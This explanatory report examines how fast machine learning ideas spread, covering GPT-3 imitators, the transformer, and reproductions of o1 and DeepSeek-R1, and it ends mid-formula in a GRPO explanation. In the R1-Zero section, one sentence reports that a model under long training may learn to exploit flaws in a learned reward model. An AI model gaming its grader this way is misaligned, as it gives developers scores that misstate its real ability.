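# How fast machine learning ideas spread once their importance is recognized

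## What counts as an idea, as recognition and as spread

Diffusion is the spread of a method or product from the people who first had it to others. What spreads in machine learning includes methods, code, data and finished models. Some methods attract little notice at first, and people see only later how much more they let AI systems do. Once people know that such a method matters, how long does it take before others can use it, and does that leave a developer or a government time to act? The answer depends heavily on what counts as the idea, whose knowledge of its importance marks the start of the period measured, and which event marks the end.

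A capability idea is a method developers use to build AI systems, such as a network design or a training procedure, that lets those systems do more, or do the same with less computing.

### Models, training and weights

A language model is a program that has learned to predict text. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between units are numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them to reduce the model's mistakes. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

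The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. During pretraining, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any task. Developers then refine it in post-training, for example through reinforcement learning, in which they reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, the technique is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR).

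Training compute is the number of calculations that a training run uses, and it accounts for much of the expense. Assembling the data, labour and computing for a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The cost of trying an idea therefore depends on which stage of training it changes. A group has to pretrain a model to try a new network design, but it can try a new form of post-training on another developer's base model if that model has open weights, which anyone may download.

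### Four things that spread separately

The easiest thing to pass on is the news that something is possible. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the danger of a general idea from the danger of specific data, such as a blueprint. He noted that merely demonstrating a feat, such as building a nuclear bomb, can make it more likely that someone else will try to copy it and succeed. Something similar happened with GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI described in May 2020. Ben Cottier studied it and eight similar models in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of case studies researched mostly in 2022. He judged that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power for such a model, and mainly lacked the insight into how useful it would be and how predictably language models improve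 with size.

Besides news of a result, most groups need a recipe, meaning a description of the training procedure detailed enough for them to attempt it. Code saves them from having to turn the description into a working system, and data saves them from collecting their own. A group that obtains the trained model can skip all of this and gain the capability without necessarily learning the method. It also spends far less. Rethink Priorities estimated the computing cost at about $240 a day for running BLOOM, an openly released model similar to GPT-3, and roughly $12 million for GPT-3's final training run.

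When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it published the weights and an outline of its training method but withheld the full procedure and the datasets (Fortune, 2025). Outsiders could run R1 immediately, but anyone who wanted to train a similar model had to work out the missing details and find their own data.

The four also differ in how fully anyone can withdraw them. A website can remove a model or a code repository, which deters casual users, but people who have already downloaded a copy keep it. News that an idea works is even harder to withdraw, because nobody can make competitors forget it.

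### Recognition by whom

Recognition is the point at which a stated group of people sees that an idea matters for capability. Saying that an idea's importance "became clear in 2020" makes little sense without saying to whom, because one laboratory may have known for months while everybody else ignored the same published paper. Recognition inside a laboratory is private, and outsiders can usually date it only from what insiders choose to disclose. Recognition by the field leaves public traces, such as a rush of papers and imitations. Governments may recognize an idea later still, since officials often learn from public announcements, though a developer could brief them in private first.

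An idea can be published long before its importance is recognized. Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for cases where drawing attention to an idea raises the risk from it, even though the idea is already published. He reasons that a person looking for a powerful method must search through many published candidates, most of them useless, and that anyone who points to the right one saves that person the search. The GPT-3 cases give this some support. Among the factors that sped up the development of similar models, Rethink Priorities ranked publicity about what GPT-3 could do first, ahead of donated computing and open software tools. However, that ranking is one researcher's judgement on a handful of cases, and he could not observe what would have happened in 2020 without the publicity.

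A late control is a restriction on publishing, sharing or using an idea that begins only after people have recognized its importance. How late it is depends on whose recognition counts. A company that starts keeping a method secret on the day its own experiments succeed is acting late relative to its own recognition, but very early relative to everyone else's. A government that waits for public proof can act only when its rivals have the same proof. Bostrom also warns that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is a dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. This effect is worth allowing for, but Bostrom does not measure its size.

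### When the clock starts and stops

A measurement of how fast an idea spreads can reasonably start from at least three points: its publication, some developer's private recognition of its importance, or the field's public recognition of it. The measurement can end at any of at least four points: when an outside group first reproduces the result, when usable code is openly available, when developers use the method routinely, or when another group's models reach equal capability.

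An invented case shows how much the choice of definitions matters. Suppose a university group publishes a training method on 3 March 2021 and hardly anyone uses it. On 3 September 2022, a company testing old methods finds that this one greatly improves its models, but doesn't tell anyone outside. On 10 February 2023, the company releases a model and names the method, and the whole field recognizes the method's importance. An outside group reproduces the result on a small scale on 3 March 2023, and code that a competent stranger can run appears on 5 May. By 10 December, most developers use the method routinely. On 10 August 2024, a rival matches the company's February 2023 model.

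| Clock starts at | First outside reproduction | Usable open code | Routine use | Equal capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | 2 years | 26 months | 33 months | 41 months |
| Private recognition | 6 months | 8 months | 15 months | 23 months |
| Public recognition | 3 weeks | 12 weeks | 10 months | 18 months |

Reports that the idea took two years to spread and that it took three weeks can both be correct, because they time the same reproduction, on 3 March 2023, from different starting points. Only the count from public recognition is relevant to a government that learned of the method when the public did. If that government needed four months to bring a control into force, the control would come after the reproduction and the open code, but before routine use and equal capability. The company had five months in which it alone knew there was anything to restrict.

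In real cases too, the measured time depends on what counts as spread. Counting from GPT-3's publication, Rethink Priorities gives seven months until DeepMind had a better model and 23 months until outside researchers could obtain one as good as GPT-3. The seven months end when DeepMind built its model, a year before it published the paper.

Equal capability is the most awkward endpoint for measuring spread, because the leader keeps improving. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why with a simple model in which an AI system's performance depends on how much its developer spends on training compute, the price of computing, and the efficiency of the algorithms. Computing gets cheaper and algorithms get more efficient, so the same money buys more performance each year. The access effect is that any fixed level of performance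 costs less, so more groups can afford it. The performance effect is that every group, including the richest, gets more performance for its existing budget. A follower can therefore match the leader's old model and still be as far behind the leader's new one as before.

Their figures for image recognition indicate the size of the access effect. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months. At that rate, a group with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach the leader's present level about 21 months later, even if both had known every relevant method from the first day. A measured capability lag, the time between one group of models reaching a level of performance and another group matching it, may therefore include a large delay in the spread of ideas or none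 at all. In the simple version of the model, everyone shares in the improvements, but Pilz and colleagues note that leaders who keep their own algorithms secret widen the gap. A ceiling on useful performance would narrow it.

### Cottier's four mechanisms

The clocks say nothing of how an idea reached its new owner. For that the most usable scheme is Cottier's. He speaks of the spread of "artifacts", by which he means trained models, code, datasets and algorithmic insights, and he confined his research to four mechanisms:

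- Open publication: the original authors make the artifact publicly available, or someone else does so with their permission.
- Replication: someone trains a model from random initial weights, with an architecture identical to that of an existing model, and its performance differs from the original's by no more than 2% on the same benchmarks.
- Incremental research: researchers make a relatively small change to an existing method and obtain a comparable or better artifact.
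- Multiple discovery: two actors independently come up with the same idea or result.

In multiple discovery, unlike the other forms of spread, nothing passes from one group to the other. Cottier includes it because secrecy would have achieved little if a second group was about to find the idea anyway.

Cottier's criterion for replication is strict about network design. A group that understands an idea but applies it in a network of a different design has done incremental research, not replication, however well the result performs. The 2% figure is looser than it looks. Cottier calls it somewhat arbitrary and says he chose it partly because Meta's developers had described their copy of GPT-3 as "comparable" to the original. That copy scored about 2% worse on average over 14 benchmarks, so it just passes a test he set with that copy in mind. Many later efforts, including the attempts to reproduce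 R1, fall outside the definition when they start from an existing base model instead of random weights. The wider term "reproduction" covers any outside group's attempt to obtain a published result by training its own model, however close the group comes.

Cottier left out espionage and leaks by staff because they did not seem to have been relevant up to then, but he listed both, along with extortion, as subjects for further research. The introduction to the Rethink Priorities series does include theft and leaks among the ways AI technology can spread. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was still no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although the report cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. This tells us rather little about how ideas spread, because weights are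 very large files, whereas an employee who changes jobs can remember a method.

Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, does not fit neatly under any of the four headings either. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated with leading ones, and the technique works even when the stronger model's weights are private. Distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself, because it needs a stronger model to copy, but it can pass on a capability to people who never learn how the original developer produced it.

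### What each kind of evidence can support

Case histories such as Cottier's provide dates and some explanation of what delayed people. They cannot establish what would have happened if a paper had not been published, so estimates of that rest on judgement. Cottier warns that he generalises from a few cases in one narrow domain and that his estimates often span an order of magnitude. Researchers can use controlled experiments to find out whether a reproduction succeeded because of the new idea or because of something already present in the base model. They change one ingredient of a training run and hold the others fixed, mostly using models small enough to train many times, so the result may not carry over to the largest ones.

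Citation counts cover far more ideas than any set of case histories could, but they only record attention among people who publish. An engineer who uses a method inside a company and writes nothing leaves no citation. Measured gaps between models reflect what systems can do whether or not anyone explains how, but they combine differences in ideas, money, data and skill. Nuclear physics and cryptography provide examples of attempts to impose secrecy after people had seen the stakes, which machine learning mostly lacks, but using them means drawing an analogy between quite different kinds of work.

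All of these sources have a selection problem, because researchers study ideas that are known to have spread. Cottier began with GPT-3 because it was famous and had imitators. If a company had recognized an equally powerful method in 2020 and kept it secret, that method would appear in no case history or citation count. Leaving out such cases may make ideas seem to spread faster, and secrecy seem less effective, than is really the case. Spread can also look slower than it was, because the "first" outside reproduction is only the first one announced, and a company that matches a rival's result has no obligation to say so. No one can count the hidden cases of either kind, so there is no simple way to correct the observed times.

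## From the transformer to copies of GPT-3, 2017 to 2022

The transformer is the network design behind GPT-3 and nearly every large language model since. Its inventors helped it spread by sharing their code within days of publishing the design. OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, so other groups had to rebuild its capabilities themselves.

### The transformer

To process a sentence, a network has to combine information from different words. The leading translation systems of 2016 read words one at a time and carried forward a running summary. For each word, a transformer computes how relevant every other word is, then mixes in information from the others in proportion to those scores. This operation, called attention, can handle all the words of a training text at once, so it suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. This makes it practical to train larger networks on more text.

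Ashish Vaswani and seven co-authors, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, which they posted on 12 June 2017. They tested it mainly on translation. A week later Google announced Tensor2Tensor, a software library that included their code, and programmers elsewhere posted their own versions that summer. On 3 April 2018 Alexander Rush of Harvard published *The Annotated Transformer*, which interleaved the paper's text with a working implementation of about 400 lines.

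The transformer's wider importance became clear with two models that were trained on large amounts of ordinary text before being adapted to specific tasks. OpenAI released the first GPT on 11 June 2018, showing that a transformer trained to predict text needed little further training to do well on many language tasks. Google researchers followed on 11 October with BERT, which learned by guessing missing words and beat the previous best results on eleven tasks. Google announced the release of BERT's code and weights on 2 November. By 5 November Hugging Face, then a small chatbot company, had a version for PyTorch, a programming toolkit that many researchers preferred to Google's own. Hugging Face expanded that version into a library for many kinds of language model, and renamed the library Transformers in September 2019.

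| Milestone | From the transformer paper | From GPT | From BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' code, 19 June 2017 | 1 week | 12 months before | 16 months before |
| *The Annotated Transformer*, 3 April 2018 | 10 months | 10 weeks before | 6 months before |
| BERT's code and weights, 2 November 2018 | 17 months | 5 months | 3 weeks |
| PyTorch version of BERT, 5 November 2018 | 17 months | 5 months | 25 days |
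| Library renamed Transformers, September 2019 | 27 months | 15 months | 11 months |

The transformer architecture had already spread by the time the public recognized its importance. A government that first saw the point of transformers when BERT appeared would have found that the code had been public for 16 months and a tutorial for six. Google could still have withheld BERT's weights, forcing other groups to train an equivalent themselves, but it could no longer have kept them from knowing how. Translation researchers had recognized the design's value in 2017, and it spread soon after that, in large part because the code was shared.

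### Who caught up with GPT-3, and when

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 on 28 May 2020. The model was essentially a much larger GPT-2, with 175 billion weights instead of 1.5 billion. OpenAI let developers use GPT-3 over the internet but did not release the weights (InfoQ, 2022). In January 2020, OpenAI researchers had already published evidence of scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction errors shrink predictably as its size, training text and computing grow. The pattern held at GPT-3's much larger scale. Other developers therefore had the idea and a good description of the design, but they had to train their own models to get the weights.

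Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities is the most detailed account of who built models like GPT-3. He counted a model as GPT-3-like if it was trained to predict text, used all its weights for every word it processed, and took at least 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. He searched a database of machine learning systems, asked specialists for other candidates, and by September 2022 had found 13 models that qualified, including GPT-3. He then studied nine models closely. Seven were GPT-3-like. The other two, GPT-NeoX-20B and the Chinese model PanGu-alpha, were weaker, but he included them because they seemed to come from failed efforts to build a GPT-3-like model.

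In choosing the nine models, Cottier gave priority to those that resembled GPT-3, were built to copy it, or seemed to have been influenced by it. This suits a study of how GPT-3 spread, but it makes the nine a poor sample for judging how often groups arrive at the same idea independently. He took dates from papers and announcements where he could and estimated the rest, with 90% intervals between one and eight months wide. Some developers of Gopher, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B gave him relevant information, but most of the developers did not. Cottier notes that his database is incomplete and that its sources are not necessarily the most reliable available.

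| Model | Developer | Made public | Who could obtain the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperClova | Naver (South Korea) | May 2021 | Not widely released |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | August 2021 | Not widely released |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | October 2021 | Not widely released |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | Not widely released |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu (China) | December 2021 | Not widely released |
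| GPT-NeoX-20B (weaker than GPT-3) | EleutherAI | February 2022 | Anyone |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | Not widely released |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | Researchers, on application |
| BLOOM | BigScience, led by Hugging Face | July 2022 | Anyone |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI (China) | August 2022 | On application |

Cottier's two main figures, seven months to a better model (Gopher) and 23 months to an explicit replication with shared weights (OPT-175B), have different endpoints. Gopher's figure runs to the end of training in December 2020, a year before DeepMind published, whereas OPT-175B's runs to publication, about four months after Meta finished training. The intervals are seven and about 19 months if both are measured to the end of training, and just over 18 and 23 months if both are measured to publication. Much of the apparent gap between a rival laboratory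 and the wider research community therefore comes from DeepMind waiting a year to publish. The first rival known to outsiders in 2021 that met Cottier's definition was HyperClova, a Korean-language model that he thought only 50% likely to be as capable as GPT-3. PanGu-alpha had more weights than GPT-3 but didn't qualify because its developers trained it with too little computing.

The 23 months may also be too short. OPT-175B passed Cottier's 2% test on average benchmark scores, but after he published, readers objected that people who used it found it much worse than GPT-3 in practice. Cottier replied that if he started again, he probably would not class it as a successful replication. The next candidate among models with shared weights is GLM-130B, released about 26 months after GPT-3. After about two hours of investigation, he judged it probably better than GPT-3, but its design is different,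 so it would count as incremental research and not as a replication. As of 15 November 2022, nearly 30 months after GPT-3, he was 90% confident that no model uncontroversially better than GPT-3 was available for anyone to download immediately.

### Incremental research first, open publication later

Rethink Priorities identified nine GPT-3-like models from other developers that came before OPT-175B, and all nine were incremental research rather than exact copies. Gopher and PaLM were larger than GPT-3, Jurassic-1-Jumbo divided text into units differently, and others worked mainly in Korean or Chinese. Cottier suggests that groups able to copy GPT-3 exactly had little reason to do so, because a better or different model is more useful and easier to publish. Counting only strict replications would therefore have missed nearly all the developers who had caught up.

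No developer made the weights of any of these nine models widely accessible, so for two years the usual way to obtain such weights was to work on a team that trained a model. Then Meta let researchers apply for the weights of OPT-175B. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 researchers (90% interval 200 to 3,000) were eligible, and he thought it more than 80% likely that Meta had already approved more than 73 people, the combined size of the core teams for the models where he had an estimate. He therefore concluded that open publication had overtaken incremental research as the main way to obtain the weights. However, he was counting people with access, and few of those who could now run a GPT-3-like model could have built one.

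### What sped the followers up

Cottier lists publicity first among the accelerating factors, followed by sponsored computing and open software tools. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper without the blog post that usually accompanied its major results, and for six weeks Google searches for the model stayed at 1 or 2% of their later peak. Searches rose steeply after 11 July 2020 and peaked in the week of 19 July. Toby Shevlane, a researcher whose 2022 thesis Cottier draws on, collected about 63,000 tweets from that month and found that the most popular came from early users showing GPT-3 writing working software. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group formed that July, later joked that the whole machine learning world had been unimpressed at first.

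The public therefore recognized GPT-3's importance about seven weeks after the paper, through demonstrations that anyone could understand. For a government that started paying attention in mid-July, the interval was a little under 22 months instead of 23.

It is much harder to show that the publicity changed what the large laboratories did. Cottier was very uncertain whether it strongly influenced particular decisions at leading developers. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told him that GPT-3 gave the company's work on larger models "an organizational push", but did not say whether the push came from early inside knowledge, the paper or the excitement in July.

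Some groups relied on sponsored computing. EleutherAI began with free access to Google's specialised chips, but VentureBeat reported that the group did not expect this to be enough to train a GPT-3-sized model in under two years. CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner moving into cloud computing, then offered its hardware in exchange for an open model that its customers could use. French research agencies paid for the computing used to train BLOOM.

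Open tools helped wealthy groups as well as poor ones. In September 2019, eight months before the GPT-3 paper, the chip maker NVIDIA published Megatron-LM, software for spreading the training of a transformer across many chips. In April 2021 its developers published a detailed account of how to scale such training to thousands of chips. The developers of OPT-175B, Jurassic-1-Jumbo, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM all used Megatron-LM code. Sid Black, the main contributor to GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that Megatron-LM was frustrating to work with but very fast.

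### The diffusion cascade

Megatron-LM is an example of what Rethink Priorities calls a diffusion cascade, in which the spread of things that help produce a closed model speeds up the spread of the model itself. Suppose only one company fully knows how to make a model. A second company then publishes software that solves part of the problem, a third describes its own training settings, and a fourth group shares a dataset. The next group to attempt the model has less left to work out, even though none of these three has released or copied the original. Cottier used his own judgement to score the contributors from 1 to 5, giving software tools 5, details accumulated from research papers 4, and open datasets and smaller open models 3 each.

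He also estimated that EleutherAI saved about a month on GPT-NeoX-20B (90% interval zero to three months) by copying its training settings from the GPT-3 paper instead of searching for its own. He estimated that the lack of open training code delayed EleutherAI by two months (one to six) and Meta by two weeks (one to six weeks), and that the lack of datasets and of code to prepare them delayed EleutherAI by about four weeks (one to ten).

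These numbers are small compared with 23 months, and they suggest that a company that withholds only its code delays a competent follower by weeks or a few months. The cascade also limits what any single company can withhold. OpenAI did not publish or explain the software it used to train GPT-3, but NVIDIA's engineers publicly filled much of that gap within a year. Cottier advises developers who want to slow the process to guard their tools, datasets and details of their computing systems as well as their weights. Other developers would have to do the same for this to work.

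### EleutherAI had the idea but not the computing

Of the cases here, EleutherAI comes closest to testing the effect of recognition alone. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) write in *EleutherAI* that the group started in July 2020 and that its first goal was a public replication of GPT-3. Most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. In *About Us*, the group described its flagship project, GPT-Neo, as a replication of the 175-billion-weight model. Its early progress notes reported that it had trained models the size of GPT-2, had code that should scale to the size of GPT-3, and had completed one training step on a network with 200 billion weights, out of the very large number of steps that a full training run takes.

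So this group saw the importance of GPT-3 within weeks and soon had code that it expected to work at full size. It released a model with 20 billion weights in February 2022, nineteen months after it formed. In its announcement, EleutherAI attributed the time this took to technical trials, tedious debugging and months of shipping delays from the chip shortage. Phang and colleagues also report that members lost interest, delivered late or did not deliver at all, which is a common problem in volunteer projects.

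Cottier counts this as a failed replication attempt, but EleutherAI's members describe it more favorably. Black first told him that they probably could have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more chips, and later estimated a 40 to 50% chance that they had the necessary skill and lacked only computing. Cottier thought even that was overconfident, since the team never faced the problems of a full-sized run, but he thought it had a more than 20% chance of succeeding by February 2022 if it had had enough computing from the start. Phang and colleagues, writing as members, think the group succeeded beyond its founders' wildest expectations. They point out that each of its four main language models was the largest public English model of its kind when it was released.

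EleutherAI's model, with 20 billion weights, was in principle large enough to match GPT-3. Scaling laws that DeepMind published in March 2022 imply that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier calculated from these laws that a model with only 15 billion weights could match GPT-3, using a third of the computing, if it learned from about 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). EleutherAI stopped at about 400 billion tokens, however, and its model performed significantly worse than GPT-3. It was still a considerable success for a group that mainly wanted an open model for research.

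### Did the large laboratories lack only the insight?

In Cottier's account, Google and DeepMind had everything they needed to build models like GPT-3 except a conviction that the models were worth building, which was the reverse of EleutherAI's position. His best evidence is that both could afford the work, but DeepMind had a better model seven months after GPT-3, while Google, by his estimate, took about 18 months. He thinks DeepMind was faster because it was already more interested than Google in scaling up language models. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that Google clearly had the resources to build such a model before OpenAI did, but that it might not have been a priority.

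Turc's remark also fits the possibility that some people at Google understood what a larger model could do but couldn't get the budget for it. She found GPT-3's performance impressive as engineering, but not surprising. An outsider can hardly distinguish a company that lacks an insight from one whose managers don't act on it, and a rival's public success would fix either problem. But if Google's engineers already had the knowledge and needed only a management decision, keeping the method secret would have protected OpenAI less than keeping the result secret.

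### What if nobody had published?

If OpenAI had published neither the scaling laws nor GPT-3, Cottier estimates that another group would have found one or the other in six months, with a 90% interval from one month to 18. To get there he first asked how much earlier GPT-3 had arrived than specialists would have expected, and combined three answers:

- The average growth in training computing pointed to a model of GPT-3's scale 25 months later than it actually came. He gave this a weight of 30%.
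- Models that used ten times the average were fairly common, and on that basis GPT-3 came only two months early. He gave this 50%.
- A researcher at an AI safety laboratory remarked that GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories forward by about a year. He gave this 20%.

The weighted average is about 11 months. Cottier lowered this to six months by intuition, because Turc had not been surprised and because interest in large language models had been growing since GPT and BERT in 2018. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about DeepMind's or Google's plans at the time.

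The result depends heavily on the weights. If the three answers counted equally, the average would be 13 months before the intuitive cut. Cottier also estimates that GPT-3 sped up the work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with the same interval. He based one estimate on the other, so the two are not independent.

Other evidence is mixed. For a year after GPT-3, nobody announced another model that met Cottier's definition, although he estimated that a year was more than enough to build one. This suggests that most followers began only after seeing GPT-3 work. But Irving told him that DeepMind started scaling up its models soon after October 2019, well before the paper. The interval is wide enough to support opposite policies. If the true figure was one month, OpenAI could have gained almost nothing by keeping quiet, but if it was 18 months, silence could have held back the idea for most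 of the time that shared weights took to appear. Rethink Priorities therefore says only that OpenAI plausibly published earlier than it needed to in order to be first.

### Code in days, large models in years

Working code spread quickly in both histories. The transformer's code was public within a week of the paper, and Megatron-LM was public before GPT-3 was. The wait for trained models varied widely. Google released BERT's weights three weeks after the paper, but researchers waited at least 23 months for weights comparable to GPT-3's.

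Google released BERT and OpenAI withheld GPT-3, but GPT-3 was also far more expensive to train, so we cannot isolate a cause by comparing the two cases. Cottier cites both factors to explain why OpenAI's restrictions held longer for GPT-3 than for GPT-2. He notes that GPT-3 took about 100 times as much computing as GPT-2 and that OpenAI offered no smaller version for download.

Image generators give some idea of how much cost matters. OpenAI also withheld the weights of its 2022 model DALL-E 2, yet much smaller organisations, including the developers of Stable Diffusion, had similar systems within months. Copies of GPT-3, which few organisations could afford to build, took about two years. Cottier attributes the difference mainly to the cost of computing. By his rough calculation, Stable Diffusion took about a sixth as many operations to train as GPT-3, on chips up to six times as efficient,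 which would make it about 36 times cheaper.

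## From o1's secret method to the reproductions of DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a US school mathematics competition, o1 averaged 74.4%, against about 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. It set off the next wave of imitation after GPT-3. Anyone copying GPT-3 had to pay for a new pretraining run, but the idea behind o1 changed only post-training, so other groups could try it on base models they had already downloaded.

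OpenAI kept o1's training method secret. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1's release, DeepSeek published R1, a model of similar ability, along with its weights and a description of its training method. For the four months in between, outsiders knew that such a model was possible but not how to make one. Comparing the periods before and after R1's release gives a natural experiment, though a rough one, because DeepSeek released the weights at the same time as the method. Better base models can't explain much of the difference between the two periods, because most of the groups that reproduced R1 started from Qwen2.5, a family of open models that Alibaba had released on 19 September 2024, a week after o1.

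### Guessing at o1 from the outside

OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, and that o1's scores rose with more of this training and with longer reasoning before answering. It published eight sample chains of reasoning but hid the full reasoning behind the answers it gave customers. It did not disclose the algorithm, the rewards or the training data.

*O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) records what the researchers tried between the day of the announcement and 8 October. They counted telltale words such as "wait" and "alternatively" in the published samples, and asked two doctoral students in mathematics to trace the logic. Harder problems had longer chains of reasoning, which contained wrong turns that the model later corrected. The researchers thought this looked like a search through a tree, in which the problem is the root, each branch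 is a possible next step, and the solver backs out of branches that lead nowhere.

They decided that they needed training examples with the wrong turns left in, and they tried four ways of making them:

- In tree search, a program explores many possible steps, a second model scores each step, and the researchers stitch failed and successful branches into one long text.
- In a propose-critique loop, the model itself chooses whether to continue, reflect, go back or stop.
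- In a debate, one model reasons and another tells it when to reconsider.
- In human annotation, people write down everything they think while solving a problem, mistakes included.

Qin and colleagues called training on such examples "journey learning". A model they trained on 327 of them scored about 8 percentage points higher on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, than a model trained only on direct solutions. They believed this was the most crucial part of o1 they had decoded, although they admitted they lacked the evidence to test their account of why long reasoning works. They had described o1's output well, but R1 would show that they were wrong to assume somebody had to construct examples of such reasoning before a model could learn it.

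Six weeks later, the second part of *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), by many of the same researchers, reported an easier method, which was to collect long solutions from o1 and train another model to imitate them. The researchers selected olympiad-level problems with numerical answers, had a cheaper OpenAI model rewrite the existing solutions in more detail, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-72B first on the rewritten solutions and then on tens of thousands of solutions from o1. By 22 November their model solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems. In the same comparison, OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September, solved 12, and the smaller o1-mini solved 21.

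The result shows that a university group could get close to o1-preview within ten weeks without knowing OpenAI's method, though a difference of one problem is too small to show that the copy was better. Huang and colleagues found the group's success somewhat alarming. They argued that researchers who rely on imitation never learn to build a stronger model themselves.

In December, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) published *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a roadmap for reproducing o1. It had four parts: giving a model basic reasoning habits, designing rewards, searching for good solutions, and training on what the search found. They modelled it on AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned by playing against itself and searching ahead for good moves. They were right to put reinforcement learning at the centre, but they also believed that o1 reasoned by search, mainly because search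 improves steadily with more computing and had worked so well in games. DeepSeek later reported that it had tried tree search and step-by-step scoring and had given up on both.

### The first rivals also kept quiet

Three Chinese companies announced reasoning models within eleven weeks of o1.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Days after o1 | AIME 2024 score | What the developer released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
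| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 44.6% | Paid access |
| k0-math | Moonshot | 16 November 2024 | 65 | About four-fifths of o1-mini's | No weights or method |
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 | 52.5% | Online access only |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba's Qwen team | 28 November 2024 | 77 | 50.0% | Weights |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 77.5% | Paper on the method |
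| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 79.8% | Weights and paper |

These are the developers' own scores, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. Still, all three companies had passed or come close to o1-preview by the end of November. Huang and colleagues graded seven attempts at o1-like models for openness. For methodology, they gave k0-math and R1-Lite zero points out of 33 and their own work all 33. The November releases therefore confirmed to outside researchers that OpenAI's result could be repeated, but gave them almost no information about how to do it.

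QwQ did give outsiders something to imitate. In January 2025 a group at Berkeley fine-tuned a model called Sky-T1 on 17,000 examples, generated mostly with QwQ. Training cost less than $450, according to Hugging Face's *Open-R1* progress report of February 2025. Capability was spreading by distillation from both the closed o1 and the open QwQ before R1 appeared.

R1's 79.8% slightly exceeded the 79.2% DeepSeek reported for the version of o1 that OpenAI released on 17 December. By that measure, DeepSeek was five weeks behind. But OpenAI had already announced o3, for which it claimed 96.7%.

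### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek described two models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1-Zero was the experiment and R1 was the product. The procedure for R1-Zero is short enough to list in full:

1. Start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for each token.
2. Put a mathematics, coding or logic question into a template that asks for the reasoning first and the final answer afterwards, each between markers.
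3. Have the model write a group of different answers to the same question.
4. Score each answer by fixed rules. A program checks a mathematical answer against the known solution, or runs code on test cases. A separate format reward encourages the model to put its reasoning between the right markers.
5. Adjust the weights so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely and the others less likely.
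6. Repeat this thousands of times.

DeepSeek trained the model without examples of good reasoning. During training, its average score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It also began to check its work and try other approaches, which Qin and colleagues had worked hard to build into their training texts by hand. When DeepSeek took the most common answer among 64 attempts, the score reached 86.7%.

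DeepSeek chose fixed rules over a reward model, a neural network trained to grade answers, because it found that during long training a model may learn to exploit flaws in such a grader. A program that compares two numbers is much harder to exploit.

### The algorithm with numbers

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is the algorithm that carries out step 5. For each answer in a group it computes an advantage, which measures how much better that answer did than the rest:

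A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58, so training pushes the model strongly towards each right answer and mildly away from each wrong one.

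On an easier question, where six of the eight answers are right, a right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and a wrong one has −1.73. In general, if a share p of the answers is right, the advantage of a right answer is √((1 − p) / p), so right answers have more effect when they are rarer. If the model gets all eight right or all eight wrong, no answer is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from the question.

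GRPO also limits the size of each adjustment. Let ρ be the probability of an answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. For each answer, the algorithm maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD

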